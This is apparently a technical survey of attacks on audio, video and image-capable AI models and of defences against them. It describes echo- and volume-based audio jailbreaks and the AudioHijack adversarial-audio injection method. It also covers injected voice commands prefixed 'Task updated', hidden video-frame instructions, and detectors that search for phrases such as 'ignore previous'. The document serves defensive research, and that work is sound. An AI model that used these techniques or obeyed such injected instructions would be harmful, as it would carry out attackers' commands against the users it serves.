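One hundred requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials, made in plain speech, succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o Audio and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding an echo raised the rate on GPT-4o Audio to 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. On more general harmful requests, most altered recordings succeeded less than 10% of the time, so the models' training seems to cover some subjects far better than others.

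Kumar and colleagues contrast these rates with 0% for typed requests to GPT-4o. The typed test used a different version of the model, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the gap comes from speech. The rise from 25% to 74% is better evidence, because only the echo changed.

Kumar and colleagues suggest normalising the audio as a defence but did not test it. Levelling the volume would undo a volume change, which on its own had a 56.7% attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro for 30 requests about child sexual exploitation. Echo is much harder to remove, and ordinary rooms produce it. A filter that reads a transcript should be less sensitive to such changes, as long as the speech recogniser still gets the words right. Kumar and colleagues also propose comparing the safety verdict on the audio with the verdict on its transcript.

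### Adversarial sound within the audible band

An attacker who plants an instruction in someone else's podcast or meeting recording has to hide it from the listener. Chen, Wang and colleagues presented such an attack, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker can alter the recording but has no access to the user's instruction, typed or spoken.

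The attacker picks a response, such as the opening of a command to send an email. A program calculates how likely the model is to give that response after receiving the recording, then adjusts the sound in small steps to make the response more likely. It does this with 100 different user instructions so that the result works whatever the user asks. It also increases the model's attention to the recording, meaning the weight the recording gets when the model chooses each token. To hide the changes, the program applies short filters that mimic a room's echo, so the distortion follows the frequencies of the original speech or music and limiting the audio to a band of frequencies doesn't remove it.

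Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models on instructions that the program had not trained on. The average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the attacker's goal, such as false claims, phishing links or unauthorised tool calls. Attacks on SpeechGPT succeeded least often, at 15% to 42%, probably because it has only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves the attacker little room for fine adjustment. Voxtral-Mini carried out a two-step attack, which listed the user's calendar and emailed it away, in only 59% of cases, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending.

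The attack is less effective on long recordings. When the program altered 15 seconds of audio, the attack on the smallest model succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%.

The attack requires the model's weights, which limits it to open models and their close relatives. Chen and colleagues also tested three commercial models, using only recordings that had already worked on local copies. Success rates for these recordings ranged from 53% to 98% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and from 52% to 97% on Mistral's small Voxtral model. They ranged from 14% to 65% on Mistral's larger Voxtral, which has the same audio encoder as the small one but a different language model.

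Chen and colleagues gave the models audio files directly and tested no speakers or phones, as Microsoft also noted in its reply. Their experiments therefore don't show that inaudible sound in a background video could hijack a smart speaker, which is how Futurism described the attack. They used formulas, not listeners, to judge how well the changes were hidden. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a quality scale with a maximum of about 4.5, but it was compared with an echoing copy of the original, not the clean recording. A listener might well notice the echo without finding it suspicious.

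They also tried several defences.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Examples of injected audio in the prompt | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six goals |
| Asking the model to review its own answer | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
| Masking some audio tokens and comparing the model's outputs | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Distorting the sound and comparing the model's outputs | AUC below 0.6 |
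| Inspecting the model's attention | Caught 93% of attacks, or 69% after the attacker adapted |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives an attack a higher score than a harmless recording, so random guessing gets 0.5. The distortions included resampling and filtering, which a gateway performs anyway, but Chen and colleagues used them only to detect attacks and did not measure how often attacks succeed when the model receives the resampled recording. They suspect that such distortions leave most of the perturbation in place. An attacker could also include the gateway's steps in the optimisation, as with JPEG compression of images.

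Inspecting attention works best but requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't normally provide. For an application that summarises podcasts or meetings, transcribing the audio first looks safer. The language model never receives the altered sound, so the attacker has to get the speech recogniser to write the instruction into the transcript.

### Whose voice carries the user's authority

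A microphone picks up everyone in the room. The channel is therefore weak evidence of the source, even though the user really is speaking.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies commands that an attacker with no access to the model plays while the user is talking. The attacker compresses and boosts the speech so that the user's voice doesn't drown it out, and begins it with a phrase such as "Task updated" so that the model takes it for a newer instruction. Across 11 models and ten ways of disguising the speech, the average success rate was 49%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27%. Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may simply be worse at understanding speech.

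Most of the tests mixed the two voices digitally, ran the tools in a sandbox and used another model as judge. In physical tests at half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the attacker's speaker pointed at the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Twenty volunteers used a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, during attacks. Ultrasonic commands worked about 60% of the time and few volunteers noticed them, though the equipment included a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker. When the commands were in a dialect or foreign language, the volunteers often heard a voice but didn't understand the command.

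**Speaker verification** compares a voice with a stored sample of the user's. Liu and colleagues decided against stored samples because many devices serve guests or several users and attackers can imitate voices. Their defence separates the recording into a main voice and a secondary one, and turns each into an embedding that represents the speaker. It blocks the request if the secondary voice is loud enough, sounds like a different person and contains meaningful words.

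| Disguise of the injected speech | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | 82% | 34% |
| Pulsed speech | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| High frequency | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% | 6% |
| Altered speed | 42% | 20% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33% | 2% |
| Inverted spectrum | 8% | 1% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

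The defence blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests when the background noise came from a station, street, bus or park, but it blocked 14% in cafeteria noise and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. It is also less reliable when the attacker replays or clones the user's voice. A mismatched voice is therefore a good reason to withhold authority, but approving a payment should require more than a match.

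**Push-to-talk** sends sound to the model only while the user holds a button. This stops commands that arrive when nobody is using the assistant, such as near-ultrasonic commands hidden in an online video, which UTSA says researchers could use to control voice assistants. It does little against Liu and colleagues' attack, which injects speech while the user is talking. They found that the attack's success rate held steady or rose as the injected speech overlapped more of the user's, so the attacker doesn't need to find a pause.

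**Confirmation** is the strongest of the three because it still works after the model has been fooled. The application should write the question from the actual tool call, including the recipient or the amount, and ask for a tap on the screen, because a spoken "yes" would come through the same microphone as the attack. It makes sense to require a tap for actions that send data out, spend money or can't be undone, whoever seems to have spoken. Asking before every action would soon train users to approve without reading, and asking only when the voice check raises an alarm would still interrupt about a third of harmless requests in that meeting room.

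Recordings are simpler. An uploaded voicemail starts without authority, like any other attachment, even if part of it is in the user's own voice.

### Video

A video file can contain pictures, one or more soundtracks and several subtitle tracks, and the viewer, the checker and the model may each get a different selection of these. Kumar and colleagues did not test video, but the way players and models handle these files gives attackers obvious openings.

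Many systems give the model only a sample of a video's frames. A system that takes one frame per second from a video with 25 frames per second uses 4% of them. An attacker who can predict which frames will be sampled could put written instructions on only those frames, each shown for a twenty-fifth of a second, too briefly for most viewers to read. A more common problem is that the model can miss something the user sees, such as a warning that appears for half a second between two samples.

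Choosing a random frame from each second makes the sample unpredictable, but an attacker can compensate by repeating the text. If one frame in every second of a one-minute clip carries it, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (24/25)⁶⁰ ≈ 91%

The gateway should choose the video frames itself, send each through the image path, and give the model those same frames instead of the video file. It can also compare each chosen frame with its neighbours, since text that appears in only one frame is rarely meant for people.

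Subtitles may be part of the picture, which requires text recognition, or a separate text track that the viewer can switch off. A user who watches without subtitles won't see an instruction in that track, but an application may still pass the whole track to the model. The gateway should send the track through the text path and align it by time with a transcript of the soundtrack. Translating or shortening subtitles legitimately changes their wording, so a sentence with no counterpart in the speech is more suspicious than one that is worded differently.

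If a file has several soundtracks, a player may choose one by the user's language while the gateway's decoder takes the first. The gateway should keep only the track the user hears, or label each track as a separate input.

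## Checking that different readings of an input agree

When a gateway compares a video's subtitles with a transcript of its soundtrack, it is running a consistency check. In general, such a check takes two readings of an input *x*, measures the distance *d* between them and holds the input if the distance exceeds a threshold *θ*:

hold *x* if *d*(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) > *θ*

*A* and *B* can be two text extractors, two safety classifiers, or one model reading two slightly different copies of the input. For text, *d* may be the share of words that differ. For yes-or-no verdicts, *d* is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

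Comparing readings does not show whether an input is harmful. If a web page shows a malicious instruction in large black letters, every program that reads the page returns the same words, so the distance between the readings is zero and the page passes. Content filters and source labels have to catch that page.

Two readers with the same weakness can agree on a wrong reading. Suppose an attack fools each reader 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools both only 1% of the time, but if both use the same text-recognition library, it may fool both 10% of the time. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes running several speech recognisers in parallel and flagging a recording when their transcripts differ widely. This works as long as recordings that fool one recogniser rarely fool another, which is less likely when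 the recognisers share components. AudioHijack's recordings sometimes also worked on a model with the same audio encoder. Comparing two unrelated programs therefore protects a gateway better than comparing two versions of the same program.

### Two extractions of one file

Comparing a document's stored text with the text on its rendered page exposes content that exists in only one of them, such as hidden paragraphs and false replacement text. The idea is older than language models. Murray traces it to work on "cloaking", in which a website gives search engines different text from what its visitors see. Researchers detected cloaking by comparing what a crawler received with what a browser displayed.

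Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector using a file's embedded text may miss an attack drawn in pixels, while one using text recognition may miss content hidden in the file's structure. A scanned letter has no embedded text, so the gateway needs a second text-recognition program to get a second reading.

The kind of difference between readings matters as much as its size. Liu and Ming's scanner never gives its highest confidence rating to a difference in reading order, because columns and tables cause such differences in ordinary documents.

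### Safety verdicts on a signal and on its transcript

A scream contains no words, so a transcript won't show it. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes a system with one classifier for the sound wave and another for the transcript. The sound classifier did much better than general audio models on the paper's own benchmark, especially where the right verdict depended on the voice or on a harmful sound. The transcript classifier worked better when its training included speech-recognition errors, which can distort an unsafe request or remove the words that make it unsafe.

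The gateway should still block a recording when both classifiers agree in labelling it unsafe. When they disagree, it should act on the stricter verdict and use the disagreement as a clue to where the problem lies. It should not trust one form in advance, because the form that produces more toxic answers can differ between models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken prompts, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to the same prompts in text.

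Processing speech directly and processing its transcript may rarely give different results when the harm is in the words. In *AHELM* (2025), a direct audio version of GPT-4o refused 99.4% of spoken jailbreaks, and a pipeline that transcribed the speech for the text version refused 98.9%. The results can differ when an attack relies on tone. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), three people each recorded 20 prompts. The attack succeeded in 25 of the 60 recordings when the speakers sounded panicked and in 19 when they sounded commanding. A transcript omits tone, so a filter applied to it can flag a request that the audio model accepts.

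The transcript loses useful cues in the same way. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models responded safely to nearly every item when the transcript stated a cue, such as someone speaking in the background, but far less often when the cue was only audible. GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but adjusted its behaviour in only 8.3%, so asking a model whether it notices a cue is a poor test of whether it will act on that cue.

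Comparing the safety verdicts on two readings of an input does little against prompt injection, because a politely worded injection seems harmless in both. The second reading also takes time. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports that transcribing speech and then moderating the text adds a delay of 250 to 320 milliseconds, which a caller may notice.

### Stability under small changes

An attack that depends on finely tuned pixels or wording often fails after a small change, while an ordinary question usually gets much the same answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, turned this into a detector for text and images. It works in five steps:

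1. Make eight altered copies of the input. For images, the default method rotates them, blurs them or reduces the number of colours.
2. Get the model's answer to each copy and convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Compute the similarity *S*ᵢₖ between every pair of answers *i* and *k*.
4. Divide each answer's similarities by their sum, which gives a distribution *Q*ᵢ that shows how answer *i* relates to all the others.
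5. Compare every two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

*D*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) log [*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*)]

JailGuard treats the input as an attack if any *D*ᵢⱼ reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images. Eight refusals would be too similar to reach it, so JailGuard also treats the input as an attack if all eight responses are refusals.

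On 400 attack images and 600 harmless ones, JailGuard had a recall of 88.25% and a precision of 74.00%. That works out to 353 attacks caught and 124 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 21%. Performance on new inputs may be worse, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold on 70% of their data and then reported results on all of it. Some false alarms are hard to avoid because harmless requests, such as one to suggest names for a chat group, can get different answers every time even when the prompt stays the same.

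JailGuard did badly on web pages. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,022 malicious images from six published attacks on web agents, and 948 harmless ones. JailGuard caught 6.8% of the malicious images and flagged 4.5% of the harmless ones, so it was barely better than guessing. Many of these attacks use visible pop-ups, posts or messages, whose text survives blur and noise. The test also used MiniGPT-4, an old and weak model that may have described the page in the same general terms every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the check on the model it protects, which requires eight extra answers from that model.

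### Whether an image's instructions fit the typed request

A check can also compare the instructions in an image with what the user typed. This can catch even a clearly visible instruction if it conflicts with the user's request. For example, an instruction on a page for the agent to export its saved passwords obviously conflicts with a request for the price of a hotel room.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) built a test from screenshots of real websites. They added text that diverted the agent from the user's request, supported the request or was unrelated to it, producing 9,954 request-screenshot pairs. Six models had to decide whether any text on the page conflicted with the request and mark where it was.

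Models often detected an attack correctly but marked the wrong part of the page as evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout scored almost the same at ranking attacks above harmless pages, but Qwen both detected and correctly located 42.6% of the attacks, while Llama did so for only 4.7% and often marked an unrelated part of the page. The best model, GPT-5.6-luna, reached 64.0%. A reviewer who relied on the marked area could easily dismiss a real attack.

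Lee and Choi then tested whether the models compared the two instructions. When a model had caught an attack, they replaced the user's request with one that endorsed the command the model had quoted, which made "no conflict" the correct verdict. GPT-5.6-luna changed its verdict 99.9% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 58.7% and Llama-4-Scout 29.9%. A model that kept its verdict was probably reacting to text that looked like an attack.

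A second test used the same request but replaced the malicious text with a command the user would want, in the same place and style. GPT-5.6-luna still reported a conflict in about a fifth of cases, and Gemma-3-27B in over three quarters. This matters because legitimate pages contain many commands, such as "Enter your card number to continue".

Splitting the work into steps helped some models. One call quoted the suspicious text, a second reduced it to a single command without seeing the user's request, and a third compared that command with the user's. On the changed-request test, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 29.9% to 91.2%, but Gemma-3-27B's fell from 52.9% to 27.0% because it quoted the wrong text more than half the time. A gateway that uses this method should check that the quoted words appear on the page.

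The check misses any attack that fits the request. If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the account number, the page still matches the user's request for a payment. A jailbreak can also fit, as when a user photographs a harmful request and types "follow the instructions in the picture".

### DefenSee

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) addresses jailbreaks that split a request between an image and typed text. The system first compares the request with small collections of known malicious and harmless examples. It runs the full defence if the request closely resembles a malicious example or doesn't closely resemble any harmless one.

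The defence prepares three readings of the picture. The first uses a heat map to separate the areas that most affect a vision model from those that tend to have little effect, the second cuts out the foreground, and the third extracts any text. GPT-4o describes the first two. The system then puts the descriptions, the extracted text and the user's typed prompt into a template that tells the target model to act as a security auditor and either refuse or answer safely.

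In this last step, which the paper calls a cross-modal consistency check, the model judges whether the combined request is harmful rather than computing a distance. This is the right test for a jailbreak because a harmful picture and a harmful prompt may agree completely.

Wang and colleagues tested DefenSee on 1,680 unsafe requests, each with three kinds of image. It reduced the average attack success rate from 46–49% to 0.9–1.7% on MiniGPT-4, and from about 40% to roughly 0.1% on LLaVA-2. It wrongly rejected 12.2% of 218 harmless requests on MiniGPT-4 and 13.8% on LLaVA-2. It took about 6.7 seconds per request, versus 5.2 seconds for the model alone.

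The image analysis may explain only part of the drop in attack success. A rival defence that only adds a warning to the prompt cut attack success on LLaVA-2 to 0.18%. On MM-SafetyBench's combined images, attack success was 1.8% with all three readings and between 1.9% and 2.3% with any one removed. The unsafe requests also include questions about health, law and personal finance, and one of the two scoring methods counted any answer without refusal words as a successful attack. A model that refused every request would score very well. Wang and colleagues left attacks with optimised pixels for later work.

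### SnapGuard

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector meant to be fast enough to run before each action of an agent that works from screenshots. The detector combines a measure of visual texture with a search for suspicious words.

The texture measure is the variance of the image's gradients, which show how sharply brightness changes at each point:

*φ*(*x*) = E[‖∇*x*‖²] − (E[‖∇*x*‖])²

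Here ∇*x* is the gradient at a pixel and E is the average over the image. Du and colleagues observed that malicious screenshots tend to be unusually smooth, so SnapGuard flags screenshots with low values. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless images would fall below it.

To check the text in a screenshot, SnapGuard runs text recognition on the original and on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted, which makes faint writing easier to read. It then searches the combined results for requests for a click, a password, a visit to a link or a change of instructions. It doesn't compare the two texts, although words that appear only in the inverted copy would be a useful warning sign.

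In a test on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images based on WAInjectBench, SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of the malicious images and wrongly flagged an average of 9% of the harmless ones. It flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. It caught about 80% of pop-ups and messages in one family of attacks, but only 13% of screenshots containing subtly altered product pictures. In the same test, JailGuard caught 8% of attacks and flagged 28% of harmless images, while GPT-4o with a detection prompt caught 55% of attacks with almost no false alarms.

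SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, and text recognition on the two copies accounted for 98.8% of that. DeepSeek-OCR, the text recognition program Du and colleagues used to supply text to rival detectors, took an average of 78.69 seconds per screenshot. At that rate, an agent that opened twenty pages would spend over 26 minutes on text recognition. A gateway can save time by running a fast program on every input and a slow one only on inputs that could lead to a serious action.

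### MPIDetector

*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) prompts a general model to act as a security researcher and return a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The prompt includes two harmless examples and two attacks. Li and Li count "suspicious" as an alarm.

To detect web pages with altered pixels, the prompt has the model examine the image's texture, read its words, and then decide whether the two fit together. Removing these instructions reduced detection of the WebInject attack from 99.8% to 66.2% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 83.4% to 11.8% on Doubao-seed-1.6-flash. But the instructions list grain and greenish tints as signs to look for, so they partly describe the attack under test. The same model also produces both readings and may make the same mistake in each.

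The next table collects the main results for the detectors. The test sets differ, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, its own images | 88.3% | 20.7% |
| JailGuard, WAInjectBench images | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt, WAInjectBench images | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| SnapGuard, average over attack types | 66% | 9% |
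| MPIDetector with Gemini, images | 98.9% | 0% |
| MPIDetector with Gemini, text | 100% | 25% |
| Text recognition and keywords, MPIDetector's images | 88.3% | 0% |

MPIDetector's 0% false-positive rate on images is weak evidence that it would seldom flag harmless images in practice. Of the 1,072 harmless images, 1,000 came from a collection of yoga photographs, while the attacks were mostly web pages. Even a simple program that extracted text and searched for phrases such as "ignore previous" raised no false alarms on this set, because yoga photographs seldom contain such phrases. The text test had more realistic harmless examples, and Gemini flagged 30 of the 120.

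Li and Li's two sets of attack images probably overlap, although they describe them as separate. One has 2,000 adversarial images and the other has 500 WebInject images, all from WAInjectBench. But Liu and colleagues list only 2,022 malicious images in that benchmark, including the 500 from WebInject.

Li and Li also report that SnapGuard flagged every harmless image. The version they tested left out the search for suspicious words and treated high visual variation as a sign of attack, whereas the original flags low variation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the original performs.

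### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Most of these tests contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs, or more, but attacks are much rarer in real traffic. If a gateway receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are malicious, a detector with 88% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 88 attacks and 2,000 harmless inputs.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
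| Alarm | 88 | 1,998 | 2,086 |
| No alarm | 12 | 97,902 | 97,914 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 2,086 alarms are real, or about 4%. If *π* is the share of malicious inputs, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*rπ* / [*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1% of inputs were malicious, about 31% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

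This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Du and colleagues rank SnapGuard above the GPT-4o prompt by F1 score, on a test in which attacks outnumber harmless images. In the stream of 100,000 inputs, SnapGuard at its average rates would catch 66 attacks and raise about 8,990 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms would be real. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, the GPT-4o prompt would catch 38 attacks and raise about 210 false alarms, so about 15% of its alarms would be real. The GPT-4o prompt would miss more attacks, but a small team could check all its alarms.

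False alarms add up when any one of several checks can flag an input. When Liu and colleagues flagged an image if any of their five image detectors did, they caught 49.8% of attacks but also flagged 13.8% of harmless images. Requiring a majority removed the false alarms but caught only 1.2% of attacks. They also estimated that a false-positive rate of 2.48% per piece of text becomes about 15.5% for an average page of 6.7 pieces, if the errors are independent. On the same assumption, an agent reading twenty such pages would hit at least one false alarm about 97% of the time.

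Blocking every input that raises an alarm in the worked example would refuse 1,998 harmless inputs to stop 88 attacks. This is reasonable only if the sender can easily try again in another form, or if the difference itself is serious, such as two account numbers in one invoice.

**Asking the user** about every alarm would produce about 23 needless questions for every useful one. The system should ask only when the answer matters, and the question should be specific. For example, "The page shows one account number and the file contains another" is much more useful than a general warning about suspicious content.

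Removing tool access is usually the best first response when readings of a document disagree. The model can still summarise the flagged document, but it can't send mail, spend money or open private files while the document is in its input. A false alarm then has little effect on a task that only involves reading. If the task needs one of those tools, the gateway can ask the user for confirmation. The model may still repeat false text from the document in its summary, so the user should see the warning too.

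Attackers can also trigger false alarms on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies ways to alter safe images so that guardrails classify them as unsafe. An attacker could use this to get a competitor's product pictures blocked or to hide a real attack among hundreds of false alarms. This risk is another reason not to block inputs automatically.

### Harmless disagreement and thresholds

People often combine words and pictures that don't match. Someone might sarcastically caption a photograph of a flooded street "Lovely weather", and a check that requires the caption and the picture to agree will flag it. Text-recognition programs have to guess at letters in poor scans, so they don't all produce the same text.

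Accents and background noise also cause errors in speech recognition. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* gives a typical word error rate of 8% to 12% for noisy speech. If two recognisers each get 10% of the words wrong in different places, their transcripts may differ in about a fifth of the words even without an attack. A threshold loose enough to tolerate these errors would also miss a single serious one, such as "transfer 100" instead of "transfer 1000", so the gateway should check separately that amounts, names and account numbers match exactly.

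Translations differ in wording even when the meaning is the same, so the gateway has to compare meanings instead of words, which is less reliable. When JailGuard translated harmless prompts into another language and back, it wrongly flagged about 21% of them.

A designer can set the threshold as Du and colleagues did, by measuring distances on harmless inputs and choosing what share of them the application can tolerate holding. The sample should match the real traffic, with separate measurements for scans, phone photographs, languages and accents. A single threshold for all speech would cause most of the false alarms to fall on people whose accents the recogniser handles badly. An attacker can exploit a looser threshold for poor scans by making a clean document look like one. The gateway can compensate by giving inputs judged by looser thresholds less access to tools.

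The right response to an alarm also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged input is malicious, *M* the cost of letting an attack through and *F* the cost of holding a harmless input. Holding is worthwhile when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In the worked example, *p* is about 4%. If a missed attack on a summary does ten times as much harm as a needless hold, the cut-off is about 9%, so the gateway should let the summary go ahead, perhaps with a warning. If a missed attack on a payment does 500 times as much harm as a needless hold, the cut-off is 0.2%, so the gateway should respond to the same alarm by holding the payment until someone has checked it.

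## How much authority models give to text, images and sound

Filters and consistency checks will miss some attacks, and the damage then depends on how readily the model acts on its input. Published results on this seem to conflict. Some studies find that models refuse a harmful request when a user types it but fulfil it when the same words appear in an image. Others find that models follow typed instructions far more readily than instructions in images.

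The first group of these studies tests refusal, which a jailbreak has to overcome, and the second tests obedience, which a prompt injection exploits. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, call the relationship between the picture and the typed prompt "symbiotic" in a jailbreak, where the typed prompt asks the model to act on the picture, and a "power struggle" in an injection, where the writing in the picture has to override the typed prompt. A model trained mostly on text may react less to words in a picture, so that it both refuses less and obeys less.

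### Refusing harmful requests

Gong and colleagues tested six open models, all now old, on 500 harmful questions. They wrote the harmful part of each question in a picture and typed a harmless line asking the model to complete what the picture showed. The average attack success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when they typed the questions. Part of the gap comes from CogVLM, which often misunderstood typed questions and so gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of them. Without CogVLM, the averages are about 82% and 52%.

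In a smaller test on three of the models, the picture and typed line together succeeded 82% to 92% of the time. Success fell to between 0% and 60% when the researchers typed all the words instead, and to between 0% and 34% when they sent the picture alone. The combination probably worked better because the harmful words in the picture bypassed text-based safety training and the typed line gave the picture the user's authority.

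Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, made a similar comparison on three larger open models. They compared putting the whole harmful request in a picture with four other ways of sending it. One was plain text, and the other three combined text with a picture that showed a related scene, the key phrase or both. Across 13 subjects, putting the request in the picture raised the attack success rate in 126 of 156 comparisons, and the mean change over all of them was a rise of 6.99 percentage points.

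The comparison with plain text is the most relevant here, and it showed a mean rise of 11.60 points. The rise averaged about 20 points for questions about law, finance, health and government decisions, and about 8 for the other nine subjects. Many questions in the first group ask for advice, and answering them does much less harm than explaining how to write malware, so the overall average somewhat overstates the danger.

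Other studies show that an image doesn't always weaken refusal.

- *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that most of its models, including GPT-5, gave more generic refusals to text-only prompts than to prompts with images.
- *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and found that refusal depended mainly on the typed query. With a neutral typed prompt, the models still refused 61% to 100% of the harmful requests written in pictures. Adding a harmful picture to a harmful typed request lowered refusals by one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 90.7% to 76.9%, while adding any picture at all raised them for Qwen3-VL-2B.
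- In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. With a blank image attached, it refused 63% of the same requests. The blank image made no difference to plainly neutral requests.

The results for sound are mixed too. *RedVox* (2026) found that open models gave more harmful answers when a request came with audio, and more still when it was spoken. Even attaching a recording of silence or noise to a typed request had some effect. *VoxSafeBench*, by contrast, found that refusal carried over from text to speech with little loss, and that Gemini models refused harmful requests more often in speech.

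A designer can't assume that a model is always more permissive in one modality. The safest approach is to run the same content filter on the recognised words in every modality, and to measure the model's refusals separately for requests that are typed, shown in an image or spoken.

### Choosing between two instructions

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, measured obedience directly with 21 pairs of instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as one to reply in French and one to reply in German. They typed one instruction in each pair and put the other in a picture. They varied the order and which instruction was typed, for a total of 420 queries to each of six models.

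All six models followed an instruction almost every time when it was the only one they received, whether it was typed or shown in a picture. Any difference when the two conflicted therefore reflected a preference, not an inability to read the pictures. In those conflicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed instruction about twice as often as the pictured one, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. The other four models fell in between.

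The two instructions were framed identically and there was no system prompt, so only their form could mark one as more authoritative. Under OpenAI's written rules, images have no authority by default, so the typed instruction would also take precedence. But the models' preference depends on the modality, not the source, so they would be just as likely to follow a stranger's typed text over a user's photographed note.

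### Rendering untrusted text as images

Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. It converts every outside document and tool result into an image of black text on a white background, and gives the model the image instead of the text. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. Pictionary doesn't filter or rewrite the outside content, so the model can still use the information in it.

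They tested the defence in two settings. The first had 56 combinations of task and attack goal, in which the user asked questions about a document that contained an instruction to call an unrelated tool. The second used 130 combinations from AgentDojo, a public test that places attacks in the tool results of agents working with banking, travel, messaging and office software. A combination counted as compromised if any of seven fixed attack texts worked.

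Fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is, so the researchers also used three kinds of adaptive attack:

- a small model trained by trial and error to write short endings for an attack text
- an agent that proposed, tested and revised complete attack texts
- seven human experts, who worked for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000

They collected every attack these methods found for the banking tasks and replayed them all against six models, as text and as images. They counted a combination as compromised after a single success. The table gives the attack success rate for text first, then for images.

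| Model | Documents, fixed attacks | Agent tasks, fixed attacks | Banking tasks, all adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% | Not tested |
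| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

Rendering never made a model more vulnerable, but how much it helped varied widely. It stopped most of the adaptive attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none of those on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The drops for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are too small to mean much. The paper says it used 45 combinations for every model, but the figures for these two fit 42, which would make each drop a single combination.

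The 97.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from tests with a system prompt that told the model to act without asking for clarification. Under the default prompt, the attacks the researchers tried never succeeded, often because the model put off financial actions that lacked details.

How well attacks still worked when rendered as images also depended on the model. In the document test, the trained endings succeeded 86.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini as text. The same endings never worked as images, and endings trained for images worked only 1% of the time. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, success fell from 92.9% to 14.3% when the text endings were rendered as images, but rose to 56.1% with endings trained for images. A test that only renders known text attacks would therefore make some models look much safer than they are.

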